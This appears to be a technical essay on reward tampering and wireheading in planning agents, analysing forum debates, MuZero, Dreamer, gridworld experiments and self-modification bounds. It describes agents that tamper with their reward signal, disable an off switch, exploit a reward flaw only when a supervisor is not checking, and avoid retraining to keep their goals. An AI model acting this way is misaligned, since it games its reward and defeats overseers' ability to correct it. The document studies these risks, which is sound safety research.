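How an agent regards its learning algorithm also depends on what it wants. Byrnes wouldn't mind if his brain gradually changed his favourite ice cream from chocolate to strawberry, but he would mind very much if it made him stop loving his children. He expects a planner to sabotage its learning algorithm by default, because most goals are easier to achieve if they stay the same. But the planner could instead learn to want the algorithm to keep editing its reward model.

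### How some concepts receive credit and others do not

Byrnes doubts that reward itself will become the goal, partly because of timing. Suppose the learning algorithm mainly credits whatever the agent was representing just before an unexpected reward. When the warehouse robot drops a parcel into the right bin, it sees the parcel fall, then the camera counts it, and only then does the number in memory rise. The algorithm would therefore mainly credit the falling parcel, because the number rises too late. This protection is incomplete for a planner, which may already be representing the number before it rises.

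Byrnes calls the other mechanism "finders keepers". Once the agent can predict a reward accurately, there is no error left to learn from, so the first good predictor keeps the credit. For example, a child learns that eating candy predicts certain rewards. Years later, the child learns that certain signals in the brain predict the same rewards, but doesn't start to crave those signals. Psychologists call a similar effect in animal learning *blocking*.

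A simple learning rule shows how this works. Let $x_{\text{bin}}$ be 1 when the robot's world model represents a parcel in the right bin, and let $x_{\text{mem}}$ be 1 when it represents a high reward number in memory. The evaluator predicts a reward of

$$\hat r = w_{\text{bin}}\,x_{\text{bin}} + w_{\text{mem}}\,x_{\text{mem}}$$

and after each actual reward r, both weights change in proportion to the error:

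$$\Delta w_i = \alpha\,(r - \hat r)\,x_i$$

The learning rate α is a small number such as 0.1. Suppose each sorted parcel brings a reward of 1 and the robot at first knows nothing about its memory. After many parcels, $w_{\text{bin}}$ is near 1 and the errors are near 0. If the robot then discovers the number in memory, the prediction is already correct, so $w_{\text{mem}}$ stays near 0. A plan to write the number without sorting any parcels therefore scores about 0.

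If the robot had known about both features from the start, the credit would have been split equally between them, giving each a weight of 0.5. Writing the number would then score 0.5, while sorting a parcel would score 1 because it also raises the number. This weak wireheading drive could still be harmful. If $x_{\text{mem}}$ grew with the size of the number, writing 10 would score 5, and the robot would prefer that to sorting a parcel.

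The order in which an agent learns concepts therefore matters. In a note added to his essay in 2025, Turner acknowledged that he had not realised in 2022 that language models already know about reward when reinforcement learning begins. This means training could reinforce thoughts about reward from the start. He has since said that he thinks direct pursuit of reward is more likely than he did then, though he still predicts that ordinary reinforcement learning won't produce it spontaneously.

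Byrnes also mentions a possible bias towards simple functions of sensory input, although he is unsure how it works. Such a bias might favour the camera's count over the more abstract idea of a correctly sorted parcel.

### Foreseeing the update means foreseeing the reward

Replying to comments on his essay, Turner described an agent that has learned to seek raspberries in a maze. Getting a blueberry would bring more reward, but training would then make the agent seek blueberries instead. Turner argued that if the agent can foresee this, it can avoid the blueberry to protect its interest in raspberries.

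Jacob Cannell objected that this agent has a "bizarre combination" of abilities, because it can predict how future rewards will change it but apparently not the rewards themselves. He argued that a sensible model-based agent would predict the higher reward and go for the blueberry. He bet that EfficientZero, a planning algorithm that learns its own world model, would do so. Turner answered that people recognised vices as self-reinforcing, and avoided them, long before they knew about reward circuits in the brain.

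Cannell is right that an agent can't predict the effect of a reward without predicting the reward. But the agent may store that prediction in either of two places. If its reward model predicts a high reward for the blueberry, the prediction directly raises the plan's score, and the planner pursues the blueberry. If only its world model predicts that blueberries bring reward, its evaluator can still give them a low score. Byrnes's design allows for this second case, but a single taste of blueberry would start to change the evaluator.

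cfoster0, in *All of cfoster0's Comments + Replies*, an archive of forum posts, made a similar point against Michael Cohen's argument for tampering. A monk may suspect that narcotics would feel more rewarding than anything he has ever done and still have no wish to take them. Cohen replied that his argument doesn't depend on an agent's deepest motives. If an agent playing a video game uses reward to refine its idea of success and then pursues success, it is deliberately pursuing reward, whatever its ultimate reason. Cohen's reply applies to agents that still use reward to find out what to do. The monk no longer does.

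In another discussion, *when is reward ever the optimization target*, the writer gwern argued that even a model-free method can produce an agent that pursues reward. Suppose researchers train a simple neural network to choose between two levers, and only the left one gives a reward. The network learns to choose left. If the researchers then stop training and move the reward to the right lever, it keeps choosing left. But a network with a memory of its recent rewards switches to the right lever after about five failures, even though its weights haven't changed. It can do this because training has produced an internal procedure for finding out which lever gives the reward.

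gwern accepts that the reverse can happen too, and that a model-based method can produce an agent that doesn't pursue reward. The lever example also doesn't settle whether such an agent would tamper, because pulling the right lever is the only way to get the reward.

Seth Herd, who has a background in cognitive neuroscience, argues in the same discussion that a planner will pursue reward if it chooses actions by their estimated future reward and estimates that reward accurately. People seem to be an exception, since most say they would refuse to enter a machine that simulated a life of perfect experiences. Herd suggests that they estimate badly because the thought of abandoning their families is so vivid that it outweighs all the pleasures they would gain. He expects more capable agents to make fewer such errors. This explanation is hard to test, because any refusal can be attributed to a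 bad estimate.

### Whether training keeps correcting the evaluator

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued in the comments on Turner's essay that an agent with a sophisticated understanding of the world will usually get more reward by choosing actions it expects to be rewarded than by trying to complete the task. Over time, gradient descent, the standard method of adjusting a neural network, should therefore favour pursuing reward. He thought an agent could learn to value the task rather than reward only if reward matched task completion perfectly in practice, which he called "an extremely strong condition".

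Lukas Finnveden made the objection more precise. He wrote that Turner's conclusion is plausible if reward matches the designers' wishes in every case except when the AI seizes control of the reward, but less plausible if small mismatches are always present. For example, an AI that learns from human feedback could almost always get slightly more reward by working out which action would get the highest rating.

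Small mismatches would undermine finders keepers in the warehouse. Suppose the robot starts with $w_{\text{bin}} = 1$ and $w_{\text{mem}} = 0$, and the camera misses one parcel in ten. At the first miss, the evaluator predicts 1, but the number in memory stays low and the reward is 0. With α = 0.1, $w_{\text{bin}}$ falls to 0.9. When the camera counts the next parcel, the evaluator predicts 0.9 and the reward is 1, so both weights rise by 0.01. The updates continue until $w_{\text{bin}} = 0$ and $w_{\text{mem}} = 1$, the only pair of weights that predicts the reward correctly in both cases. The evaluator then predicts a reward of 1 for a plan to write the number directly.

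This example has only two concepts, and a real agent would have many more. The concept "parcels that the camera can see" would predict the rewards just as well as the number in memory. A robot that valued those parcels might turn their labels towards the camera, but it wouldn't necessarily rewrite its memory. Byrnes replied to Finnveden that other features of training could also favour a policy that earns slightly less reward. One is regularisation, which discourages a network from fitting its training data too closely.

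In a debate with cfoster0, Thane Ruthenis argued that varied training narrows the range of goals an agent can end up with, since each new situation carries information about what the training is meant to achieve. He wrote that a perfectly varied process would leave only one goal, though real training only approximates this. But variety helps to separate two goals only if they lead to different behaviour in some training situations. If the robot can never write to its memory during training, then training it in a thousand different warehouses may not show whether it would do so if it could.

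If training stops before the evaluator learns to track the reward signal, later mismatches between the two can no longer change the evaluator, but it can keep changing after deployment if training continues and its predictions are still wrong.

### Whether exploration ever reaches the tampering action

The robot would learn to value the number in memory most quickly by writing it once and receiving the reward. With $w_{\text{mem}}$ at 0, the evaluator would predict a reward of 0, the actual reward would be 1, and the weight would rise by 0.1. Turner accepts that an agent that hits its reward button early in training will become more likely to hit it again. He recommends keeping the button out of reach until the agent can foresee what pressing it would do.

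A strong enough search over all possible policies would find the ones that tamper, because they earn the most reward, but an agent that learns from experience doesn't search all policies. Byrnes pointed out in the discussion of Turner's essay that perfect exploration would include dropping an anvil on your own head. If an agent's early rewards happen to give it a desire to complete the task, it may later be capable enough to avoid experiences that would replace that desire. The researcher Richard Ngo added that incomplete exploration could leave an agent with other goals even if it didn't deliberately avoid any experiences.

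Daniel Filan wrote a story of this kind, which Turner agreed was a fair example of his view. In the story, training with human approval first makes an agent honest. The agent later realises that deceiving people would bring more approval, and it avoids deception so that training can't reinforce it. Filan doubted his own story, because training in a complex environment should also reinforce trying new things in case they turn out well. Turner replied that agents may learn to be more selective about what they try, just as he is curious about mathematics but not about a life of crime.

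Wei Dai suggested that an agent might reach the idea of tampering by thinking. If the reward is one of its inputs, a curious agent could notice the number, see that its own behaviour affects it, and consider whether increasing it would be good. Even if the agent answers no, a small change that made it answer yes would raise its expected reward, so training should push it in that direction. Pope objected that the usual algorithms can't do this, because they reinforce only what the agent has tried. Oliver Sourbut largely agreed, but noted that learning can spread from one action to similar ones, and that many of the most impressive systems use a model to look ahead. A planner with such a model can evaluate tampering before trying it, but will choose it only if its evaluator gives the imagined result a high score.

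Charlie Steiner proposed a test in a simple grid. An agent does an easy task near its starting point. Later, in another part of the grid, an automatic system sets a pattern of buttons, and that pattern determines the reward by a rule that is slightly difficult to learn. The pattern matches the agent's performance 99 per cent of the time and gives a random reward otherwise. Steiner made a different prediction for each type of agent:

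- An agent trained entirely by gradient descent would almost never learn to use the buttons if pressing them at random usually brought a very bad reward.
- A sizeable fraction of model-based agents such as EfficientZero would learn to use them, even with that risk.
- Agent57, which its designers built to explore difficult games, would be much more successful at it.

Turner said he would make somewhat similar predictions, so he and Steiner seem to agree that planning and exploration make tampering more likely. Turner's claim is about an agent that doesn't encounter the button until it is capable enough to foresee the effects of pressing it.

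### What the evaluator takes as its input

Two contributors to a discussion of *clarifying wireheading terminology* disagreed about whether planning with the current evaluator is enough to prevent tampering. One argued that it is, giving the example of a cleaning robot that scores each plan by how much rubbish it expects will be left.

The other replied that this depends on what the evaluator has learned. It could score tampering highly, and seizing the source of reward would also protect the evaluator from further changes. The contributor bet that an evaluator whose training started from the weights of GPT-3, an early large language model, would give a high score to a plan to type a command and then feel "really really really amazingly good", because it would have learned how people write about pleasure. Such an agent could choose to tamper the first time it thought of doing so, without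 having been rewarded for tampering before.

The first contributor then narrowed the claim to evaluators that, like Hibbard's, score the modelled state of the world instead of predicting future reward signals. But a capable agent's world model will also contain variables for the camera and the number in memory. If training determines which variables the agent values, the agent may learn to value those.

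Byrnes suggests that designers could find the concept of the reward signal in the agent's world model and fix its desirability at neutral. They could also find the concept of the learning algorithm continuing undisturbed and make it highly desirable, so that the agent would welcome correction. Both proposals require tools that can locate a particular concept inside a large learned model.

He also proposes splitting the evaluator in two, as he thinks the brain does. Dozens of learned functions would each assess one aspect of a plan, and a simple formula would combine their results. People could then change an agent's priorities by adjusting the formula, without waiting for new training, much as hunger raises the value of any plan that leads to food. But the assessments would still be learned, and could come to depend on the wrong variables. If designers fixed the warehouse robot's $w_{\text{mem}}$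 at 0, the camera's mistakes would still produce errors, and training could shift the credit to the next best predictor, such as the camera's count.

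## Whether MuZero and similar algorithms foresee changes to their own models

Jacob Cannell and Charlie Steiner both made predictions about EfficientZero, a version of MuZero that needs less training data. MuZero is one of the best-known planners that learn their own reward model, value function and world model. Its search can predict that an action will change the reward it receives if its past experience includes similar actions. But the search never simulates a change to MuZero's own networks, and can account for one only through records of what happened after earlier changes.

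### How MuZero chooses an action

Schrittwieser, Antonoglou and colleagues (2019), in *Mastering Atari, Go, Chess and Shogi by Planning with a Learned Model*, trained MuZero to play three board games and 57 Atari video games without giving it the rules. It has three neural networks, whose parameters (or *weights*) they write together as θ:

- The *representation network* h turns recent observations into a hidden state, $s^0 = h_\theta(o_1, \dots, o_t)$. In Atari, its input is the last 32 frames of the game and the last 32 actions.
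- The *dynamics network* g takes a hidden state and a possible action, and predicts the immediate reward and the next hidden state, $(r^k, s^k) = g_\theta(s^{k-1}, a^k)$.
- The *prediction network* f takes a hidden state and predicts a policy and a value, $(p^k, v^k) = f_\theta(s^k)$. The policy gives each action a probability.

The output of g that predicts reward is the *reward head*, and the output of f that predicts value is the *value head*. Together they are MuZero's evaluator.

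Before each move, MuZero runs a tree search made up of many short simulations. Each simulation goes as follows:

1. It starts from the present hidden state and follows actions that have scored well so far, or that the policy favours but the search has rarely tried.
2. When it reaches a point that the search has not visited before, it calls g for the reward and the next hidden state, then f for the policy and value there.
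3. It adds up the predicted rewards along the path and the discounted value at the end, and uses the total to update its estimate for every action on the path.

After 50 simulations in Atari, or 800 in a board game, MuZero picks an action, usually one that the search tried often.

Every simulation in a search uses the same network parameters, θ. Training is a separate process, and the program that plays the games receives a new copy of the networks every 1,000 training steps. In the search, an action can change the hidden state but not the functions that compute a reward and a value from it.

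### What the networks learn from

The training process takes a stretch of past play, runs the networks forward five steps along the actions that MuZero took, and compares their predictions with three targets. The reward target is the reward that MuZero observed. The policy target is the share of simulations that the search gave to each action. The value target combines n observed rewards, u, with ν, the value that the search estimated n steps later:

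$$z_t = u_{t+1} + \gamma u_{t+2} + \dots + \gamma^{n-1} u_{t+n} + \gamma^n \nu_{t+n}$$

In Atari, MuZero's value target is a 10-step bootstrapped return. In board games, the value target is the final result, and MuZero doesn't train its reward head.

The hidden state only has to help predict the three targets. It doesn't have to match the real state of the game or contain enough detail to redraw the screen. Researchers call such a model *value-equivalent*, meaning that planning in it should give the same values as planning in the real environment. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents MuZero as proof that a model can be useful without predicting pixels. If the warehouse robot used MuZero, training would push its hidden state to follow the camera's count rather than the actual number of parcels wherever the two differed, because the count determines the reward.

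### A switch that raises the reward

Suppose the warehouse robot uses MuZero and receives a reward of 1 for each step it spends sorting parcels. A switch on the wall multiplies all later rewards by ten. Pressing it takes one step, during which the robot receives no reward. The discount factor is 0.9, so sorting forever without pressing the switch has a discounted return of 10.

If the robot has pressed the switch before, its training data contain presses followed by rewards of 10, and the reward head learns to predict them. The value head takes longer. If it still predicts a value of 10 at first, the value target for the state just after a press is 65.1 from ten observed rewards plus 3.5 from the old estimate, or 68.6. Further training raises the prediction towards 100. A five-step plan that starts with a press then scores

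$$0 + 10\,(0.9 + 0.81 + 0.729 + 0.656) + 0.590 \times 100 \approx 90$$

The search therefore favours pressing the switch. MuZero's networks learn the same predictions whether the switch works by reward-function tampering or input tampering, since both produce records of a press followed by rewards of 10.

If the robot has never pressed the switch, the prediction depends on how the networks generalise, and the search may never compute it. Schrittwieser and colleagues note that the networks quickly learn not to predict actions that never occur in the training data. The search gives an untried action a priority proportional to its probability under the policy. If that probability is 1 per cent, the priority stays below about 0.09 over 50 simulations, on a scale where estimated values run from 0 to 1, so the search would probably never simulate a press. However, MuZero chooses its actions partly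 at random during training, and a few chance presses could supply the missing data.

### A switch that leads to retraining

Now suppose the switch starts a maintenance program that retrains the robot's evaluator three steps later, but doesn't directly change the outside reward. The retrained reward head outputs 10 whatever the robot does, and the value head outputs 100 to match. The robot then idles, and the reward it actually receives falls to 0.1 a step.

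A robot that has no record of earlier presses can't foresee any of this. Its current networks predict that sorting will keep bringing a reward of 1, so a plan that starts with a press is worth 0.9 × 10 = 9. The robot leaves the switch alone only because pressing it wastes a step. If the switch were a tile on the robot's shortest route, the robot would step on it.

Suppose the developers let the robot press the switch in several episodes. They restore the old weights after each episode and keep the records. The observed rewards after a press are 0, 1, 1 and then 0.1 at every step, for a total value of 2.4. A value head that learned this figure would steer the search away from the switch.

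MuZero's value target, however, uses only the first ten of those rewards. The rest comes from ν, which the retrained robot calculated with its inflated evaluator. The target for the step at which the robot pressed the switch is therefore

$$0.9 + 0.81 + 0.38 + 0.349 \times 100 \approx 37$$

This is well above 10, so the restored robot would learn to press the switch, although it would receive less reward by doing so.

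The result is different in MuZero Reanalyze, a variant that recalculates the last term with recent weights and uses n = 5. With the restored evaluator, the target starts at about 7.8 and falls towards 2.4 as training continues, provided the observations show that the robot has pressed the switch.

### Comparison with the three planners

MuZero's search always scores the future with its current networks, as the ignorant and realistic planners do. But this doesn't make the robot leave the first switch alone, because MuZero's reward head estimates an outside signal and is not a goal. Once MuZero has learned that the signal will rise, planning with the current reward head leads to the same choice as hedonistic planning.

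| What the switch does | What the training data contain | Closest planner | Where the match is imperfect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raises the outside reward | Earlier presses | Hedonistic | The present evaluator predicts the higher reward; no later evaluator is involved |
| Causes retraining | No presses | Ignorant | An ignorant planner may foresee the change and leave it out of its score; MuZero can't represent it |
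| Causes retraining | Presses, with ν from the restored evaluator | Realistic | MuZero learns from earlier cases and can't work out the result of a first press |
| Causes retraining | Presses, with ν from the retrained evaluator | Hedonistic | The later evaluator supplies only the end of the value target |

Without earlier presses, MuZero also resembles a TI-ignoring agent, although its designers did not choose this behaviour for the sake of safety.

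### Whisky and gold

In the retraining example, MuZero can learn about its changed behaviour because its value target includes rewards that the changed robot earned. Some learning algorithms leave such behaviour out of their targets. Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) tested this in *AI Safety Gridworlds* with a small grid in which an agent looks for gold.

Reaching the gold gives a reward of 50 and ends the episode, and each step gives a reward of -1. Drinking a flask of whisky on the way gives a reward of 5 but raises the agent's exploration rate to 0.9, so it acts at random most of the time. The agent's observations include whether it has drunk the whisky. Its evaluator stays the same, so this tests only whether an agent accounts for its own changed behaviour.

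Suppose the gold is five steps away through the whisky and seven steps away around it, and that a drunk agent takes 40 steps on average to get from the whisky square to the gold. Without discounting, walking around is worth 50 − 7 = 43. Drinking would be worth 5 + 50 − 5 = 50 if the agent could still walk straight afterwards. Because it can't, drinking is worth 5 + 50 − 41 = 14.

Leike and colleagues trained two versions of Rainbow, a deep reinforcement learning algorithm, for a million steps each. One used the Q-learning update and the other used SARSA. The two rules set different targets for the value of an action:

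$$\text{Q-learning: } r + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(s', a') \qquad\qquad \text{SARSA: } r + \gamma\, Q(s', a')$$

Here s′ and a′ are the next state and action. Q-learning computes the whisky's value as if the agent could then walk straight to the gold, while SARSA's target reflects the mostly random steps that follow. The Q-learning agent drank the whisky, but the SARSA agent learned to avoid it.

Leike and colleagues explained the results by the difference between *on-policy* and *off-policy* learning. SARSA is on-policy, which means it learns the value of the behaviour that produces its data, while Q-learning is off-policy and learns the value of the best policy it could follow.

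### Which action enters the learning target

*How RL Agents Behave When Their Actions Are Modified* (Langlois and Everitt, 2021) shows that the on-policy/off-policy distinction doesn't fully explain the difference. It extends the MDP with a rule $P_A(a \mid \pi, s)$, which gives the probability that action a is carried out in state s under policy π. The rule can represent a supervisor who overrides the agent, a damaged motor or the effect of whisky.

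Under such a rule, SARSA has two versions. *Empirical SARSA* uses the action that was carried out in its learning target, while *Virtual SARSA* uses an action drawn from the agent's policy, as if nothing would modify it. Both are on-policy. Langlois and Everitt proved that Q-learning and Virtual SARSA nevertheless converge to the same values, the values for a world without modifications, if they keep visiting every state and action and Virtual SARSA gradually stops exploring.

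They tested these algorithms and an evolution strategy, which compares whole policies by their total reward, on three tasks. The first was a smaller version of whisky and gold, where 90 per cent of a drunk agent's actions were random and tended to lead away from the goal. The second, also from Leike and colleagues, had an interruption tile that stopped the agent half the time and a button that disabled the tile. In the third, which was new, the agent chose whether to do a task in simulation or in reality, and could complete it honestly or exploit a flaw in the reward. Honest work earned 0 in simulation and 2 in reality, while exploiting the flaw earned 1 and 3. Before the agent did the real task, a supervisor simulated its policy. If the policy exploited the flaw, the supervisor forced the agent to abort, for a reward of −3.

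| Algorithm | Drinks whisky? | Disables the off switch? | Choice in the third task | Reward for that choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Q-learning | Yes | No | Real task; exploits the flaw everywhere | −3 |
| Virtual SARSA | Yes | No | Real task; exploits the flaw everywhere | −3 |
| Empirical SARSA | No | Yes | Simulated task; exploits the flaw everywhere | 1 |
| Evolution strategy | No | Yes | Real task; exploits the flaw only in reality | 3 |

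On the third task, each algorithm learned the same policy in all 100 of its training runs. The evolution strategy received the most reward by behaving well whenever the supervisor was checking. Langlois and Everitt argue that Q-learning and Virtual SARSA may be preferable on this task, since the supervisor can at least see from their failures that the reward is flawed.

Each algorithm that avoided the whisky also disabled the off switch, because both behaviors come from predicting how later actions will be modified. Choosing between realistic and TI-ignoring planners involves the same trade-off. Designers can partly avoid it by changing what the agent records. If a drunk Q-learning agent stores the action it intended instead of the one it carried out, the randomness appears to come from the environment, and the agent learns to avoid the whisky.

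### How MuZero would treat the whisky

Leike and colleagues deliberately set n = 1 in their experiments with Rainbow. They write that with n = 3, the agent soon learns to avoid the whisky even with the Q-learning update, because its targets then include rewards from steps it took while drunk. MuZero's Atari targets include rewards from ten steps, so its value head should learn to predict lower returns when the agent is drunk.

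The search could undo this. If the training data record the actions carried out, the dynamics network learns what each action does when it succeeds. The search then simulates every action after the whisky as if it will succeed. In the example above, a search that stops at the whisky square would use the value head's estimate and score drinking at 14. A search that continues four more steps would find the gold and score drinking at 50. A deeper search could therefore make MuZero more likely to drink, though the final choice would depend on how the search averages over long and short paths.

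Much of MuZero's behaviour in Atari doesn't depend on deep search. Schrittwieser and colleagues found that its scores stopped improving at about 100 simulations per move, and that it played well even with a single simulation, which is equivalent to following the policy network alone. So a MuZero agent could press or avoid a switch mainly out of learned habit.

### Predictions about unfamiliar behaviour

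A realistic planner has to score the behaviour of later versions of itself. In *What model does MuZero learn?* (2023), He, Moerland and colleagues measured how well MuZero's model can do this. They trained 30 agents on Cart Pole, where the agent balances a pole on a moving cart, 30 on Lunar Lander, a simulated moon landing, and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. They saved the networks at several stages of training and compared the total reward the model predicted for a sequence of actions with the total reward the game gave.

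The predictions were very accurate over short sequences of actions, but the errors grew over longer ones (up to ten steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and five in Breakout), even when the actions came from the policy that had produced the training data. He and colleagues then tested every possible sequence of eight actions in Cart Pole and four in the other two games. The errors were larger for sequences the agent was less likely to choose. Pressing an unfamiliar switch would be such an unlikely action.

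Another experiment used the model from one stage of an agent's training to score the same agent's policy from another stage. Each model was most accurate for the policy from its own stage. Early models scored later policies very inaccurately in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. The effect was weaker in Breakout, perhaps because five steps were too few for the policies' rewards to differ much.

The experimenters gave the model the later policy. A realistic planner would have to predict that policy before scoring it, and MuZero has no network that predicts how training will change its policy. Retraining the evaluator could also change behaviour much more than ordinary training did in the experiment.

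He and colleagues also tested how well the model could support planning by itself, by replacing the value head with random simulated play and removing the policy's influence on the search. The search then worked to some extent in Cart Pole but failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. When they restored the policy's guidance, planning did better than the policy alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but not in Breakout. The guidance keeps the search near familiar actions, where the model is more accurate. It could also keep MuZero from considering an unfamiliar switch, although a search that did consider the switch might choose it because the model greatly overestimated its value.

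All three games were deterministic and fully visible to the agent. He and colleagues caution that their conclusions may not hold for algorithms with additional training objectives, such as EfficientZero. Their results therefore don't settle Cannell's bet about the blueberry.

### Dreamer

Dreamer, another family of model-based algorithms, does most of its planning during training. *Learning Transformer-based World Models with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (2025) explains that Dreamer learns a policy network and a value network from its world model's representations. Dreamer trains the policy on imagined futures, which the reward head scores using its weights at that point in training. When the agent acts, it follows the policy without a search. Like MuZero, Dreamer can predict a switch that raises the reward if its data contain one, but it doesn't predict an update to its own reward head.

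*Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (2026) describes a reproduction of Dreamer 4 in which this separation is clear. The reward head takes its input from a few special parts of the network called agent tokens. These can use information from the whole world model, but the rest of the world model can't use information from them. The reward head's computations therefore can't directly affect the imagined future.

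The world model also keeps detail that has no effect on reward. When the experimenters let the reward head's training signal adjust the world model, a standard measure of image quality hardly changed, from 35.67 to 35.68 decibels. A robot of this type could therefore represent the parcels and the camera's count separately even if only the count affected its reward, but its reward head would still learn from the count.

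*World Models for Anomaly Detection during Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Inference* (2025) describes an experiment in which DreamerV3, an earlier version of Dreamer, was trained and the simulation was then abruptly altered. In a walking task, the error in DreamerV3's reward predictions rose clearly as the simulated walker lost its usual posture and speed. The experiment changed the walker's world rather than the reward head, but a change to either would be absent from the training data.

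### The missing direct test

As of early December 2026, nobody appears to have published an experiment in which a MuZero- or Dreamer-type agent could alter its own reward or value model. The AIXI-like agents of Majha, Sarkar and Zagami planned by tree search and could replace their reward function, but they had no neural reward model to retrain. The whisky and gold task is still in use, now with language-model agents. In *Discovering Agentic Safety Specifications from 1-Bit Danger Signals* (2026), the instructions describe the whisky only as an item worth 5 points, so the agent has to discover its effect by experience. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) also includes the task. Neither study tests a planner that can change its own learned reward model.

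*Satisfied, Not Solving* (Metoyer, 2026) reports the closest recent experiment on tampering. Its agents were rewarded for picking up a key, unlocking a door and reaching a goal. They also received a reward for relieving three artificial needs that grew over time. One action reset all three needs to zero. Taking that action is input tampering, in the terms of Everitt and colleagues.

An agent could never get more than 0.75 reward from its needs in an episode, however often it reset them. Metoyer calculated that on every layout he sampled, an agent could get at least 1.46 by resetting its needs once or twice and also reaching the goal. Yet the trained agents solved the task in only 2 of 80 runs when they could tamper, compared with 71 of 80 when they couldn't. They succeeded in every run where he added a penalty of 0.1 for each reset.

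Like Africa and Ting, Metoyer used a model-free method, PPO. The agents' actions also stayed close to random, so they had largely failed to learn the task and had not settled into consistently tampering. When Metoyer instead calculated the best plan on a smaller grid with known rules, the plan was to reset the needs once or twice and then go to the goal. Exact planning and trial-and-error learning thus gave very different results with almost the same reward. A MuZero agent combines planning with learned predictions, so it could resemble either.

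To tell the three planners apart, an experiment would need a switch that retrains the agent's reward head without changing the outside reward. It would also need to compare agents that had seen the results of earlier switch presses with agents that had not.

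## Whether the theoretical guarantees survive errors in learned models

Theorem 16, which states that a realistic planner makes no harmful change to itself, assumes that the planner optimises perfectly. It also defines harm by the planner's own beliefs and utility function. A weaker form of the guarantee still holds if every error is small, but the proofs require a limit on the largest error, and training a neural network doesn't provide one. A change to the agent's own evaluator would usually be unfamiliar to the agent, and He and colleagues found that MuZero's predictions are least accurate for action sequences it rarely takes.

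### Four kinds of imperfection

Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, kept the 2016 model of Everitt and colleagues but relaxed perfect rationality in four ways:

- An *ε-optimizer* may choose an action whose expected discounted value is up to ε below the best available.
- An *ε-misaligned* agent has a utility function that differs from the correct one by at most ε at any step.
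- An *ε-ignorant* agent gives each possible event at the next step a probability that is wrong by at most ε.
- An *impatient* agent uses a discount factor γ that is smaller than the correct one, γ*.

The misaligned, ignorant and impatient agents all optimise perfectly according to what they believe. For each, Tětek and colleagues calculated the most value the agent could lose from step t onwards, as measured at step t. Utility per step lies between 0 and 1, so an agent with γ = 0.99 can never lose more than 100.

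| Imperfection | Limit on the loss from step t | With ε = 0.01 and γ = 0.99 |
|---|---|---|
| Optimisation | $\min\left(\frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}, \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right)$ | 0.01 at first, 100 after about 917 steps |
| Utility | $\frac{2\epsilon}{1-\gamma}$ | 2 |
| Beliefs | $\frac{2}{1-\gamma} - \frac{2}{1-\gamma(1-\epsilon)}$ | 99.5 |
| Discounting | $\approx \frac{2(\gamma^*)^{-1/\log_2 \gamma} - 1}{1-\gamma^*}$ | 87, if the agent uses 0.9 and the correct factor is 0.99 |

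The published discounting formula is missing a minus sign in the exponent, and without that sign the loss would exceed the maximum. The optimisation limit is the only limit that grows with time.

### How a small optimisation error grows

The optimisation limit takes only a few lines to derive. Suppose that by step t the agent has changed itself so that it will lose, on average, an amount δ of the value it could still obtain. Seen from the first step, that loss counts for only $\gamma^{t-1}\delta$. The agent was an ε-optimizer at the first step, so its whole plan loses at most ε:

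$$\gamma^{t-1}\delta \le \epsilon \quad\Rightarrow\quad \delta \le \frac{\epsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}}$$

No agent can lose more than the maximum value, 1/(1 − γ), which gives the other part of the limit.

With γ = 0.99, the limit grows tenfold about every 229 steps, so it rises from 0.01 to 100 in about 916 steps. Tětek and colleagues describe an agent that comes close to this limit. At each step, the agent can work for a utility of 1 or do nothing for a utility of 0, and it passes control to a new policy. The first 917 policies work and all the later ones do nothing. Discounted to the first step, the loss from doing nothing is slightly less than 0.01, so the starting policy qualifies as an ε-optimizer. From step 918 on, the agent loses all the utility it could have earned.

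More accurate optimisation only delays this. If ε is 0.0001 instead of 0.01, the limit reaches 100 about 458 steps later. Heavier discounting makes it happen sooner. With γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.01, the limit reaches its maximum of 10 after about 66 steps.

Someone who really cares about the future as little as the discount factor implies has lost almost nothing. But designers often discount because it makes planning easier to compute, and they still want the agent to work well later. Tětek and colleagues consider self-modification a serious problem in that case, and in slides on the same work they call exponential discounting "the culprit".

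The limit also applies only to the average loss over possible futures. Suppose an observation has a probability of 0.0001 at the first step, and the agent switches to a policy of doing nothing forever if that observation occurs. The average loss is 0.0001 × 99, or just under 0.01, but the agent loses 99 if the observation occurs. An ε-optimizer with ε = 0.5 could also accept the chess program that a perfect optimizer rejected for mishandling one rare reply, since that program lowered expected value by only 0.5.

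### What the comparison with a fixed agent assumes

Tětek and colleagues conclude that an ε-optimizer that can modify itself may lose exponentially more than one that can't. In their proof, they say the optimisation guarantee "stays the same" over time for the agent that can't modify itself. This doesn't follow from its policy being fixed, because a fixed policy can be to work for 917 steps and then stop. That policy is within 0.01 of the best at the first step but loses everything from step 918.

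The agent without self-modification is safe only if it is an ε-optimizer after every history. A planner that replans at each step may meet this condition, provided its error stays below ε every time. A self-modifying agent would also lose at most ε if all its later versions met this condition. The danger of self-modification is therefore that an agent may replace the planner that would have kept its later errors small. The warehouse robot does this when it alters its evaluator, because the altered evaluator scores all its later plans.

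These are worst cases, and Tětek and colleagues don't predict that every agent will deteriorate this badly. Their model also includes nobody who could correct the agent. They ask whether an agent that knew about its own errors would be more reluctant to modify itself, but point out that this knowledge might not help, because the agent's reasoning about its errors could contain errors of the same size.

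### Why errors in knowledge do not grow

An agent that optimises perfectly with slightly wrong knowledge never accepts a change that looks harmful according to that knowledge. This is enough to limit its loss if its estimates are close to the truth. Suppose the agent's estimate of every policy's value, after every history, is within Δ of the true value. Then

$$\text{true value of the best policy} \le \text{its estimate} + \Delta \le \text{estimate of the chosen policy} + \Delta \le \text{true value of the chosen policy} + 2\Delta$$

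The middle step holds because the agent chooses the policy with the highest estimate. If its utility function is wrong by at most 0.01 a step, then Δ is at most 0.01 × 100 = 1, and the agent loses at most 2.

Errors in beliefs can do far more damage because they compound. In an example by Tětek and colleagues, the agent receives a utility of 1 at every step until a failure occurs, and 0 from then on. The safe action never causes a failure, while the risky action causes one 2 per cent of the time. The agent believes that both have a 1 per cent risk, so it has no reason to prefer the safe one, even though each of its probabilities is wrong by only one percentage point. If it always takes the risky action, its expected value is about 34 instead of 100.

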